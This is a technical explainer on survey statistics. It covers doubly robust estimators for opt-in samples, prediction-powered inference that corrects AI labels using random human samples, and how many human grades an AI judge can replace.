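The first sum can be computed from the volunteers alone. The second is a population total, which a random sample can estimate, so *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) replaces it with a weighted sum over the reference sample. Earlier researchers had pooled the two samples and estimated the chance that a person in the pool came from the volunteers, which is different from the chance that a member of the population volunteers. In the paper's simulations, weighting by the inverse of the pooled probability left at least half of the bias, even with the right variables in the model.

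The other remedy is *mass imputation*. The researchers use the volunteers' data to fit a model m(z) that predicts a person's answer from their characteristics. They then predict an answer for everyone in the reference sample and average the predictions using that sample's weights. In the example, they would predict 60 percent for each graduate and 30 percent for each non-graduate, and again get 42 percent. The matching that Pew tested is a version of mass imputation.

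Mass imputation is much safer when the people who supply the answers are also a random sample. Yang and Kim explain that the estimate is then approximately unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong, as long as the weighted prediction errors add up to zero in the sample used to fit the model. That sample represents the population, so the errors roughly cancel in the population too. If the answers come from volunteers instead, the errors may cancel among them but not in the population.

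### Why one correct model is enough

Weighting fails if the model of who takes part is wrong, and mass imputation fails if the model of the answers is wrong. Chen and colleagues combine the two:

estimate = Σ_ref d_k m(z_k) / Σ_ref d_k + Σ_vol [X_k − m(z_k)]/π(z_k) / Σ_vol 1/π(z_k)

Here X_k is person k's answer and d_k is their weight in the reference sample. The first term is the mass-imputation estimate. The second is the average prediction error among the volunteers, weighted to represent the population. The estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning that it converges to the true value as the samples grow if either model is correct.

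The club example shows why. Suppose the prediction model ignores education and predicts 50 percent for everyone. Graduates' answers average 10 points above the prediction and the others' average 20 points below it. With the right weights, the average error is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 points, which lowers the estimate from 50 to 42 percent. Now suppose the predictions are right but the researchers give every volunteer the same weight. The errors average zero within each group, so they also average zero overall, even with the wrong weights, and the estimate is still 42 percent.

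| Predictions | Weights | Average prediction | Average error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 42% | 0 | 42% |
| Wrong | Right | 50% | −8 points | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50% | 0 | 50% |

With both models wrong, the estimate in this example is no better than the raw average.

Chen and colleagues checked this with 500 simulated volunteers and a reference sample of 1,000. The volunteers' raw average was 28 percent too high. When they left an important variable out of one model, the estimate that relied on that model alone was still about 25 percent too high. The doubly robust estimate was within 0.2 percent of the truth on average, whichever model lacked the variable.

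If researchers choose the respondents at random, they know π(z) exactly, so one of the two models is right by design. The predictions then don't bias the estimate, however inaccurate they are, which is why the same formula can correct AI labels when people label a random sample of items.

### Nine opt-in samples and two government surveys

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 9,301 interviews that Pew had bought in 2015 from eight suppliers of opt-in samples. The two reference samples were the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a health survey of 441,456 people, and the volunteering supplement to the Current Population Survey, with 80,075 people. Both were far larger than the dataset they were meant to correct, but neither contained the answers Pew was interested in.

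The opt-in respondents were unusually well educated. About 42 percent had a degree, compared with 31 percent in the Current Population Survey. The difference in volunteering was even bigger, as 51 percent said they had volunteered, compared with 25 percent in the government survey.

The researchers first used only characteristics that all the sources shared, such as age, race, education and employment. They then added the others that Pew's data had in common with the Current Population Survey, including income and volunteering. These are the doubly robust estimates:

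| Share of adults who | Raw | Basic characteristics | With volunteering and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part in school groups | 21.0% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Take part in service organisations | 14.1% | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Often talk with neighbours | 46.1% | 45.8% | 40.1% |
| Vote in local elections | 75.0% | 71.7% | 68.3% |

Adjusting for the basic characteristics hardly changed the figure for school groups, but adjusting for the additional ones cut it by more than a third. The health survey had no question on volunteering, and adjusting for its own additional questions, such as those on smoking, home ownership and children in the household, still gave an estimate of 19.8 percent. The same opt-in data therefore gave an estimate of about 20 or 13 percent, depending on which questions the reference survey included.

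Close agreement between weighting, mass imputation and the doubly robust estimate is weak evidence that no important variable is missing, because all three methods use the same variables. Chen and colleagues took the agreement in their study as a sign that the models fitted reasonably well. With the basic characteristics, all three methods put participation in school groups between 20.5 and 20.8 percent, but after the researchers added volunteering and income, the estimates fell to between 13.1 and 13.8 percent.

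The researchers suggest that the lower figures are closer to the truth. They are probably right, but they had no benchmark to confirm it. Some of the change may also reflect measurement error. If some of the 51 percent were bogus respondents who had not volunteered, giving them less weight would also reduce the effect of their false answers about school groups.

### When selection depends on the answer

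All these methods assume, as ordinary weighting does, that among people with the same values of the shared variables, taking part is unrelated to the answer. This assumption is usually called *missing at random*. The name is misleading, because volunteers can be very unrepresentative as long as the shared variables account for how they differ from the population.

Suppose that in the club example, members are twice as likely to answer the survey as non-members with the same education. Membership among the respondents is then 75 percent for graduates and 46 percent for the others. Mass imputation applies these rates to the graduates and non-graduates in the whole population. Weighting gives each education group its correct share of the population but leaves the rates unchanged. The doubly robust estimate adds the average prediction error among the respondents, which is zero. All three methods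 give 58 percent, which is 16 points too high.

Yang, Kim and Song (2019), in *Doubly Robust Inference when Combining Probability and Non-probability Samples with High-dimensional Data*, note that researchers cannot verify the assumption from the data, so they tend to collect as many potentially relevant variables as they can. Including too many irrelevant variables makes the estimates unstable. Their procedure keeps any variable that helps predict either participation or the answer, because a variable that adds little to one model may be essential to the other.

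The methods also work only if everyone has some chance of taking part. Weighting can't make an online panel represent people who never use the internet if the panel contains none of them. The farm estimator doesn't have this problem, because the random sample includes outcomes for farms that could never have been in the file.

### What the newer methods improve

Recent work mostly makes better use of the same information. Leedy and Kim (2026), in *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random*, return to the pooled sample but work out the correct probability for it. If someone has a chance π_V of being among the volunteers and π_R of being in the reference sample, and the two samples are independent, then the chance that they are a volunteer, given that they are in at least one sample, is

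π_V / (π_V + π_R − π_V π_R)

Fitting this expression to the pooled data gives more precise estimates of π_V. In a simulation where the participation model was correct, the weighted estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.126, compared with 0.154 using Chen and colleagues' method.

For a doubly robust version, Leedy and Kim use *generalised entropy calibration*. This is calibration weighting with totals estimated from the reference sample, where the weights must also reproduce the total of a function of the estimated chance of taking part. If the participation model is correct, the weights approach the inverse of the chances of taking part. If the answers depend linearly on the characteristics, matching the characteristics is enough to remove the bias. The method's error was the same as the earlier doubly robust estimator's, to three decimal places, in the three simulations with a linear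 outcome, and 2 to 3 percent lower in the three with a curved outcome.

Leedy and Kim also tested their methods on a survey about culture that included many followers of arts organisations. They treated its 113,549 respondents as the whole population and repeatedly drew a non-random sample of 4,000 and a random reference sample of 1,000. To estimate the share of people who had been to a classical music event, they used the answers of the 4,000 and only the background variables of the 1,000. The typical error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points from asking the 1,000 directly. This is impressive, but the background variables included the answers to nearly all of the survey's other questions, and few reference samples share that much with an opt-in survey. The method also requires knowing each volunteer's chance of being selected for the reference sample, which is hard to work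 out if that sample has a complex design.

Sometimes people in the reference sample have answered the question too, but nobody can tell which of them are also in the volunteer data. For this case, Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data*, take a weighted average of the random sample's own estimate and the doubly robust one. If the two have equal variances and a correlation of r, the average is 2/(1 + r) times as efficient as either. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is equivalent to having a third more data, and the combination can never be more than twice as efficient as the better of the two estimates. The weights depend only on the estimates' variances and their correlation, so a very large volunteer sample can receive nearly all the weight even if it is biased. It therefore makes sense to check first that the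 two estimates agree, which Seaman and colleagues also discuss.

Logistic regression may also misrepresent how participation depends on people's characteristics, for example if education affects participation only among the young. In *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples*, Dai, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of taking part with a neural network, which can fit such patterns without the analyst specifying them. They simulated a case in which the usual participation model misrepresented this relationship and the prediction model lacked an important variable. The usual doubly robust estimate was about 24 percent too low, four times as far off as weighting alone. With the neural network, the average error was below 0.3 percent.

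In that simulation, the network had all the relevant variables and only had to learn the shape of the relationship between them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs sufficiently rich shared variables and requires everyone to have a non-zero chance of participating. They also reanalysed Pew's 2015 data using the health survey and the basic characteristics. For participation in school groups, the usual doubly robust estimate was 20.3 percent, the neural version was 19.9 percent, and weighting with the network alone gave 17.1 percent. With an ordinary regression, the extra questions in the Current Population Survey had moved the same estimate to 13 percent.

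## Prediction-powered inference: correcting AI labels with a random human sample

Pew's opt-in interviews were hard to correct because the government surveys did not contain the answers Pew wanted. A team checking AI labels can avoid this problem by drawing items at random and asking people the same question about each item that it asked the AI. The correction is then unbiased no matter how poor the AI labels are, although poor labels save little human work. The method's current name comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023).

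### A million transcripts

Suppose a team has a million transcripts of conversations with a chatbot and wants to know what share of them contain unsafe advice. An AI labels them all and flags 8.2 percent. People then label 1,000 transcripts that the team has drawn at random, and their labels count as correct:

| | People flag it | People don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags it | 50 | 30 | 80 |
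| AI doesn't | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The AI flagged 8 percent of this sample and the people 6 percent, so the AI's figure was 2 points too high. Subtracting 2 points from 8.2 percent gives 6.2 percent. If F_i is the AI label of transcript i and Y_i is the human label (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise), the calculation is

estimate = (1/N) Σ_all F_i + (1/n) Σ_sample (Y_i − F_i)

Random sampling gives every transcript the same chance, n/N, of being in the sample. Averaged over all the samples the team could have drawn, the second term is therefore

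(1/n) × Σ_all (n/N)(Y_i − F_i) = mean(Y) − mean(F)

where the means run over the whole pool. The first term is mean(F), so the two add up to mean(Y), the true share. The AI labels have cancelled out, and the proof would work just as well for an AI that tossed a coin.

The quality of the AI labels does affect the precision. The team knows the first term exactly, so all the uncertainty comes from the residuals:

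variance = (1 − n/N) × S_e²/n

Here S_e² is the variance of the residuals. The residual is −1 for the 30 false alarms, 1 for the 10 misses and 0 for the other 960 transcripts. The variance is therefore 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.63 points. The human labels alone give an estimate of 6.0 percent with a standard error of 0.75 points. Without the AI, the team would need about 1,420 human labels to match the corrected estimate's standard error.

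### How much weight to give the AI

This simple correction can also be less precise than ignoring the AI. If the AI had flagged 160 of the 1,000 transcripts, including 55 of the 60 that people flagged, it would have made 105 false alarms and 5 misses, and the standard error would be 1.0 points. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that in general, when the sample is a small part of the pool, the simple correction loses precision if the variance of the AI labels is more than twice their covariance with the human labels.

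Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this by adding a tuning parameter, λ:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_sample Y_i + λ × [(1/N) Σ_all F_i − (1/n) Σ_sample F_i]

This estimate starts from the human average and adjusts it for chance differences between the sample and the pool. The AI flagged 8.0 percent of the sample but 8.2 percent of the pool, so the sample probably contains slightly too few unsafe transcripts. Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the AI's averages over the sample and the pool have the same expected value.

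The variance is (1 − n/N)/n × [S_Y² − 2λC + λ²S_F²], where S_Y² and S_F² are the variances of the human and AI labels and C is their covariance. It is smallest when λ = C/S_F², the slope from regressing the human labels on the AI labels. In the example, C is 0.05 − 0.06 × 0.08 = 0.0452 and S_F² is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, so λ is 0.61. The estimate is then 6.0 + 0.61 × 0.2 = 6.12 percent.

With yes-or-no labels, there is an easier way to get the same number. People agreed with 62.5 percent of the AI's flags and flagged 1.09 percent of the transcripts the AI had passed. Applying those rates to the whole pool gives 0.082 × 62.5 + 0.918 × 1.09 = 6.12 percent. This is poststratification, with the AI label dividing the pool into two cells.

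Substituting the best λ into the variance gives

variance = (1 − n/N) × S_Y² × (1 − r²)/n

where r is the correlation between the human and AI labels. In the example r is 0.70 and r² is 0.49, so the standard error falls to about 0.53 points. With the AI that flagged 160 transcripts, tuning would lower λ to 0.34 and the standard error from 1.0 points to 0.64.

| Estimate | Unsafe transcripts | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
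|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.0% | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| Simple correction | 6.2% | 0.63 | about 1,420 |
| Tuned correction | 6.1% | 0.53 | about 1,970 |
| AI labels alone | 8.2% | 0.03 | about 145 if the truth is 6.2% |

### What the million AI labels are worth alone

An analyst who treated the AI labels as correct would report 8.2 percent, plus or minus 0.05 points. If the true rate is 6.2 percent, that estimate is 2 points too high, or more than 70 of its standard errors. Its bias-adjusted effective sample size is then (0.062 × 0.938)/0.02², or about 145. The team doesn't know the true rate, but over the tuned estimate's 95 percent interval, from 5.1 to 7.2 percent, the effective sample size ranges from about 50 to about 670.

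This looks like the big data paradox, but the bias comes from measurement error. The data defect correlation does not describe this kind of bias, just as it does not describe the false claims in the bicycle census. The law of large populations doesn't apply either, because an AI that over-flags by 2 percentage points does so whether the pool has ten thousand transcripts or a billion.

Meng's identity describes the error of the simple correction if R marks the transcripts that people labelled and the value of interest is the residual. For a random draw from a million items, the correlation between R and the residual is typically about 0.001. The error is then about 0.001 × √(0.999/0.001) × 0.199, or 0.63 points, which equals the standard error.

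### Estimators from the 1970s

The simple correction is the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. Mozer shows that the tuned correction is also an old formula, the generalised regression estimator, with λ as the regression slope. This is the regression estimator from calibration weighting, with the pool size and the total of the AI labels as the known totals.

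Mozer argues that the machine-learning literature has not fully acknowledged these origins. This criticism is a little unfair to the original paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues explicitly say that their estimator for a mean is the difference estimator.

The two fields do differ about where the randomness comes from. Survey statisticians usually treat the pool as the entire population, so the average AI label is a known number. Machine-learning researchers usually treat the pool as a sample from an endless supply of similar items, which adds a term to the variance:

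variance = σ_e²/n + σ_F²/N

Here σ_e² and σ_F² are the variances of the residuals and the AI labels in that endless supply. With a million transcripts, the second term is about 0.2 percent of the total, so the choice hardly matters, but it matters more with a pool of a few thousand.

### The limit on the gain

If the pool is the population, n human labels with the tuned correction are worth n/(1 − r²) human labels without it. More AI labels cannot raise this, because the formula does not contain their number. If the pool is itself a sample from something larger, its size matters, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula as

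n_eff = n / [1 − r²(1 − n/N)]

Wei and Zhu give an example with 1,000 survey answers and predictions that have an r² of 0.60. With predictions for 10,000 people, the 1,000 answers are worth as much as 2,174 answers without predictions. With predictions for 100,000 people, they are worth 2,463. The extra 90,000 predictions therefore add the equivalent of fewer than 300 answers, and further predictions could add at most 37 more, because the limit is 2,500.

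| Correlation between human and AI labels | Most that 1,000 human labels can be worth | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 2,778 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 10,256 | 90% |

The last column is r². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb for planning a study and reports that the formulas matched simulations well except with fewer than 20 human labels. Arawjo's simulations suggest that the AI labels are worth using once r² reaches about 0.4, but not when it is below 0.2.

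The percentage of items on which people and the AI agree is a poor substitute for the correlation between their labels. In the transcript sample, they agree on 96 percent of transcripts, but the AI only about doubles the value of the human labels. An AI that never flagged anything would agree with people on 94 percent of transcripts and add no information.

The gains in the first applications were of this modest size. Angelopoulos and colleagues took datasets with known answers, hid most of the labels, and counted how many labels an analyst would need to detect a given effect reliably:

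| Question | Labels with the simple correction | Labels without predictions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure and chemical modifications | 316 | 799 | 60% |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Income, from census data | 177 | 282 | 37% |
| Health insurance, from census data | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
| Median activity of a gene | 764 | 900 | 15% |

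In every case, the interval from the predictions alone missed the true value.

Savings of this size do not always justify having the AI label the whole pool. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human comparison at about $1.30 and an AI comparison at about one cent. At those prices, a million AI labels cost $10,000 and save the team about 970 human labels, which would cost roughly $1,260. Having the AI label a random 10,000 transcripts would cost $100 and still make the 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,800. Labelling the other 990,000 would cost $9,900 and add the equivalent of only about 170 human labels. That would not be worthwhile even if each human label cost $16, as the lawyers' judgements did. Labelling the full million makes sense mainly if the team also needs the labels for something else.

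### Using the same human labels twice

The team has to estimate λ, and normally does so from the same 1,000 transcripts. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic showed that as the number of human labels grows, the tuned correction is at least as precise as the human labels alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied small numbers of human labels, which is when people most want help from an AI. They showed that for normally distributed labels and an unlimited pool, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.03 with 1,000, so it is not a problem for the transcripts.

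Mani and colleagues also found that reusing the labels slightly biases the estimate and makes its interval too narrow. To fix this, they use *cross-fitting*, which splits the human labels into halves, estimates λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias, but each λ is estimated from only half the labels, so with 20 labels the correlation has to exceed 0.35. With so few labels, fixing λ at 1 may be safer if the AI is fairly good.

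A worse problem arises if the AI was trained on the human labels. It will then make smaller errors on those items than on the rest of the pool, so the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues tested this on house prices, with 1,000 labels for the analysis and another 1,000 for training. When they trained the prediction model on both sets, the 90 percent intervals for two of the regression coefficients contained the true value only 51 and 54 percent of the time. When they kept the analysis labels out of training, coverage was close to 90 percent.

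A team with no other labels to train on can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). The method divides the labelled items into several groups and predicts the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so no item's residual comes from a model trained on that item's label. Adjusting an AI judge's prompt after looking at its disagreements with people is also a form of training, and Arawjo recommends doing it on a separate set of items.

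### Comparing two groups

A correction that is right for the whole pool can be wrong for every part of it. Suppose half the transcripts come from an old version of the chatbot and half from a new one, and 6.2 percent of each version's transcripts are unsafe. The new version discusses risks at greater length, and the AI often mistakes this for unsafe advice. On average, the estimates would be:

| Version | AI labels alone | One correction for both | Separate corrections |
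|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 7.2% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| New | 9.2% | 7.2% | 6.2% |

A single correction subtracts 2 points from both figures, so the gap between them does not change. Mozer proves in general that if δ is the average residual in a group, a pooled correction leaves the difference between new and old with a bias of δ_old − δ_new, which here is −1 − (−3) = 2 points. More human labels do not reduce this bias, because they only make the pooled correction more precise, and that correction cancels out of the comparison. The standard error of the gap would be about 0.05 points, so the team would conclude with near certainty that the new version was worse.

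The remedy is to sample and correct each group separately. This is standard practice in survey sampling, but Mozer found little mention of it in the machine-learning literature. With 500 human labels for each version, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the team could easily miss a real difference of 2 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 6,300 human labels in total.

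If both versions have answered the same prompts, people can label both answers to each sampled prompt. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the tuned correction to the difference between the two answers' labels, which allows for any difference in how the AI treats the two versions. On six sets of machine-translation data, this paired design was generally more efficient than using separate inputs for each system. The share of human labels saved is again a squared correlation, here between the human and AI differences. If an AI recognises which prompts are dangerous but cannot tell which version handled them better, its labels would correlate well with human labels on single answers but save almost no human labelling in the comparison.

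Skipping the correction is unsafe even when the AI labels agree closely with human labels. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which the two conditions were equally good. In one case with yes-or-no labels, the AI and human labels had a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81. Tests on the raw AI labels still found a difference about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With the correction, the rate stayed close to 5 percent. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition.

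### Borrowing from related tasks

Correcting every group separately takes many human labels, so researchers may want to borrow information from similar tasks. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) examines whether chatbots answer election questions differently when a user mentions their race or party. The researchers had 72 comparisons, each with 186 pairs of answers, but could get human ratings for only 40 pairs in each.

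Emmenegger and colleagues used the other comparisons to learn to predict human scores from AI scores. They applied this to the comparison of interest, then corrected the result with that comparison's own human labels. The intervals became narrower, and errors in the predictions could not bias the estimate. Using the other comparisons' average residual for the correction would bring back the pooled bias.

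They also proved that with a tuned correction, the translation can help only if it is not a straight line, because stretching or shifting the AI scores doesn't change their correlation with the human scores. The translation therefore can't help with the transcripts, because a yes-or-no flag has only two values and a straight line can always join two points. To benefit from it, the team would have to ask the AI for a graded score.

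In a test that used another model's scores in place of human ratings, confidence intervals with a tuned λ missed the true value too often at these sample sizes. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore fixed λ at 1 for the human data.

### When the pool or the AI changes

The estimate is proven unbiased only for the million transcripts. Suppose they come only from users who agreed to share their data, and that other users account for 40 percent of all conversations, with 9 percent of those conversations unsafe. The unsafe share of all conversations is then 0.6 × 6.2 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.3 percent, just outside the tuned interval. This is selection bias, so the data defect correlation does apply to it. The best remedy is to draw the pool at random from all conversations. If the team cannot do that, it can weight the pool to match known totals, such as the mix of topics, but this is no more reliable than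 it was for Pew's panels.

The AI can change too. Mozer notes that companies often update their language models without notice, so one version may label the human-checked sample and another the rest of the pool. Suppose a new version flags 7.0 percent of the same transcripts. Subtracting the old 2 points would lower the estimate to 5.0 percent, even though the transcripts haven't changed. The human labels are still valid, so the team can run the new version on the 1,000 human-labeled transcripts, which costs about $10, and calculate new residuals. To do this, it has to record which version produced each label. If the transcripts are new, it also needs new human labels, because even an unchanged AI may make different mistakes on them.

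### What the newer framework adds

Survey statisticians have mostly estimated averages and totals. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the correction to medians, regression coefficients and any other quantity that minimises an average convex loss. The same correction can also apply to the loss used to train a model.

A regression slope is the simplest case. Suppose the team wants to know whether longer conversations are more likely to be unsafe. In the AI labels, the unsafe share rises by 0.5 points for every ten extra messages. In the human-labelled sample, the residual falls by 0.3 points for every ten extra messages, because the AI over-flags long conversations. The corrected slope is their sum, 0.2 points. Subtracting 2 points from every transcript's AI label would have left the slope at 0.5.

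A median takes more work, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. Suppose people and the AI score each transcript's severity from 0 to 100. For each possible median, the team calculates the share of AI scores in the pool at or below that value, then corrects it by adding the human share minus the AI share in the sample. The confidence interval contains every value whose corrected share is close enough to 50 percent, given the sampling error.

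Mozer also credits the newer work with making λ an explicit choice, handling models trained on the same labels, and providing easier-to-use software. Survey sampling offers formulas for more complicated sampling designs, rules for deciding which items people should label, and routine checks on the residuals. For the transcripts, one such check is to compare the average residual for each chatbot version before using a single correction for both.

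## AI judges: how many human labels they can replace

If people grade n answers drawn at random and an AI judge grades the whole pool, the tuned correction can give an estimate as precise as one from up to n/(1 − r²) human grades alone, where r is the correlation between human and AI grades. The judge can replace more human labels when this correlation is stronger, but the saving tends to be modest for the newest models, partly because a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can never replace more than half the human labels.

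### Two ways to correct a pass rate

Suppose a model has answered 100,000 customer questions, and a team wants to know its pass rate, the share of answers that are correct. An AI judge passes 74 percent of them. People grade a random sample of 400:

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass it | 252 | 28 | 280 |
| People fail it | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 288 | 112 | 400 |

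The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good answers that it passes, 252/280 = 0.90. Its *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails, 84/120 = 0.70. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes a share

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 73.3%

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The residual correction is simpler. People passed 70 percent of the sample and the judge passed 72 percent, so the team subtracts 2 points from 74 and gets 72 percent.

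Both methods start from the human pass rate of 70 percent and add a multiple of the gap between the judge's pass rates in the pool and in the sample, which is 2 points. The residual correction multiplies the gap by 1, and the sensitivity and specificity correction multiplies it by 1/0.60, or 1.67. The tuned correction uses the multiple that minimises the variance of the estimate, here 0.625.

| Method | Multiple | Pass rate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
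|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 70.0% | 2.3 | 400 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.67 | 73.3% | 3.0 | 240 |
| Average residual | 1 | 72.0% | 2.0 | about 530 |
| Tuned correction | 0.625 | 71.3% | 1.8 | 640 |

The sensitivity and specificity correction does worse here than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores the more direct evidence that people passed 70 percent of a random sample. With a large pool, its variance is (1 − r²)/r² times that of the estimate from human labels alone, so it helps only if r² is above 0.5. In the example r² is 0.375, even though the judge agreed with people on 84 percent of the answers.

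### How the corrections compare in practice

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this ordering holds for yes-or-no labels whenever the human sample is random and the judge does better than chance. In large samples, the tuned correction has the smallest variance, followed by the simple residual correction. The sensitivity and specificity correction has the largest variance unless the judge is perfect. A maximum-likelihood estimate also uses error rates but is as precise as the tuned correction. It fits the pass rate and both error rates to all the data at once. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly uses a constrained likelihood, which can also let the judge's error rates differ between kinds of answer.

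In simulations with 2,000 items, 20 to 200 human labels, and judges that were 60 to 80 percent accurate, the tuned correction typically gave intervals 35 to 55 percent narrower than the simple correction did. With a 60 percent accurate judge, the sensitivity and specificity correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as the tuned correction did.

Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They took three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge them, and kept a random tenth of the human votes, which is 41 to 49 votes per match-up. The 90 percent intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

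| Method | Width of interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Tuned correction | 27 to 30 |
| Average residual | 35 to 44 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 76 to 96 |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. The tuned correction did not help much either, since 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the textbook formula. The judges were poor at this task. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. With win rates near 50 percent, that implies an r² between 0.02 and 0.22, so even with an unlimited pool the judges could have replaced only 2 to 22 percent of the human votes. Using the judges without any correction was worse, because for some match-ups the resulting intervals never contained the true win rate.

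One advantage of the sensitivity and specificity correction is that it can reuse old human labels. Suppose the team in the first example releases a new model with a true pass rate of 85 percent, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge will pass 0.90 × 85 + 0.30 × 15 = 81 percent of its answers. Subtracting the old residual of 2 points incorrectly gives 79 percent, while the formula for θ gives exactly 85 percent.

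Reusing old error rates only works if no change to the judge, the prompt or the graded model has shifted them much. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity ranged from 0.44 to 0.74 depending on Claude's opponent, though some of that spread is noise from the small samples. A change of prompt can move the error rates much further. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, the open model Qwen3.5-27B recognised 92 percent of the sound proposals and 37 percent of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 30 percent of the sound ones and 92 percent of the unsound ones. If half the proposals were sound, the same judge would approve 78 percent of them under the first prompt and 19 percent under the second. The judge was about equally informative under both prompts, since the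 two percentages add up to a similar total.

### The factor-of-two theorem

Developers most need human labels for their newest models, which existing judges are least likely to outperform. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge agrees with the human grades no more often than the model gives a good answer, then r² is at most 0.5. Combining the human labels with the judge's labels then gives an estimate at most as precise as one from twice as many human labels, however many answers the judge grades.

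The theorem assumes that human and AI grades are both pass or fail, that people grade a uniform random sample, and that the judge is right at least half the time. It also assumes that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the grades, not the content of the questions. Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's pass rate makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

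One of the proof's two parts uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method meeting these conditions can beat the tuned correction's limit of n/(1 − r²).

The other part limits r². Dorner and colleagues do this by checking every candidate for the maximum, but their proof for judges that give graded scores is shorter and covers this case too. Let b be the model's pass rate. For each grade the judge can give, let s be the share of answers with that grade that people pass. In the worked example, s is 0.875 for answers the judge passes and 0.25 for those it fails. The best prediction of the human grade from the judge's grade is s, and its mean squared error is the average of s(1 − s). This gives

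r² = 1 − average of s(1 − s) / [b(1 − b)]

Now imagine a grader who passes each answer with probability s. This grader agrees with people at a rate of s² + (1 − s)², which equals 1 − 2s(1 − s). Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's own agreement rate is no higher than b, this grader's average agreement rate isn't either. The average of s(1 − s) must then be at least (1 − b)/2, and substituting that gives

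r² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b)

Since b is at most 1, r² is at most 0.5. By the same formula, n human labels can be worth at most 2b × n labels. For a model that passes 70 percent of the time, the limit is 1.4n, and it gets close to 2n only for a model that passes almost every time.

If a model has a pass rate of 90 percent, 900 of 1,000 answers are good and 100 are bad. The most useful judge with 90 percent agreement fails all 100 bad answers and, by mistake, 100 good ones. Only people can find out which half of the failed answers are fine, and this limits how many human labels the judge can replace. Its r² is 0.44, so adding the judge is as useful as having 1.8 times as many human labels.

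An AI judge can be unbiased and agree with people on most answers without reducing the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model passes 95 percent of the time and the judge fails a random 5 percent of the model's answers. The judge's average is correct, and it agrees with people on 90.5 percent of answers, but its grades don't replace any human labels because they are uncorrelated with people's grades.

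The theorem also rules out the sensitivity and specificity correction for frontier models, which leaves the other correction. The sensitivity and specificity correction improves on human labels alone only when r² is above 0.5, and r² never exceeds 0.5 under the theorem's conditions.

### Savings on existing benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in human labels on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the judge's answers as the answer key. Adding the judge's labels was equivalent to having less than twice as many human labels, except when flagship models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the gain stayed below a doubling even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

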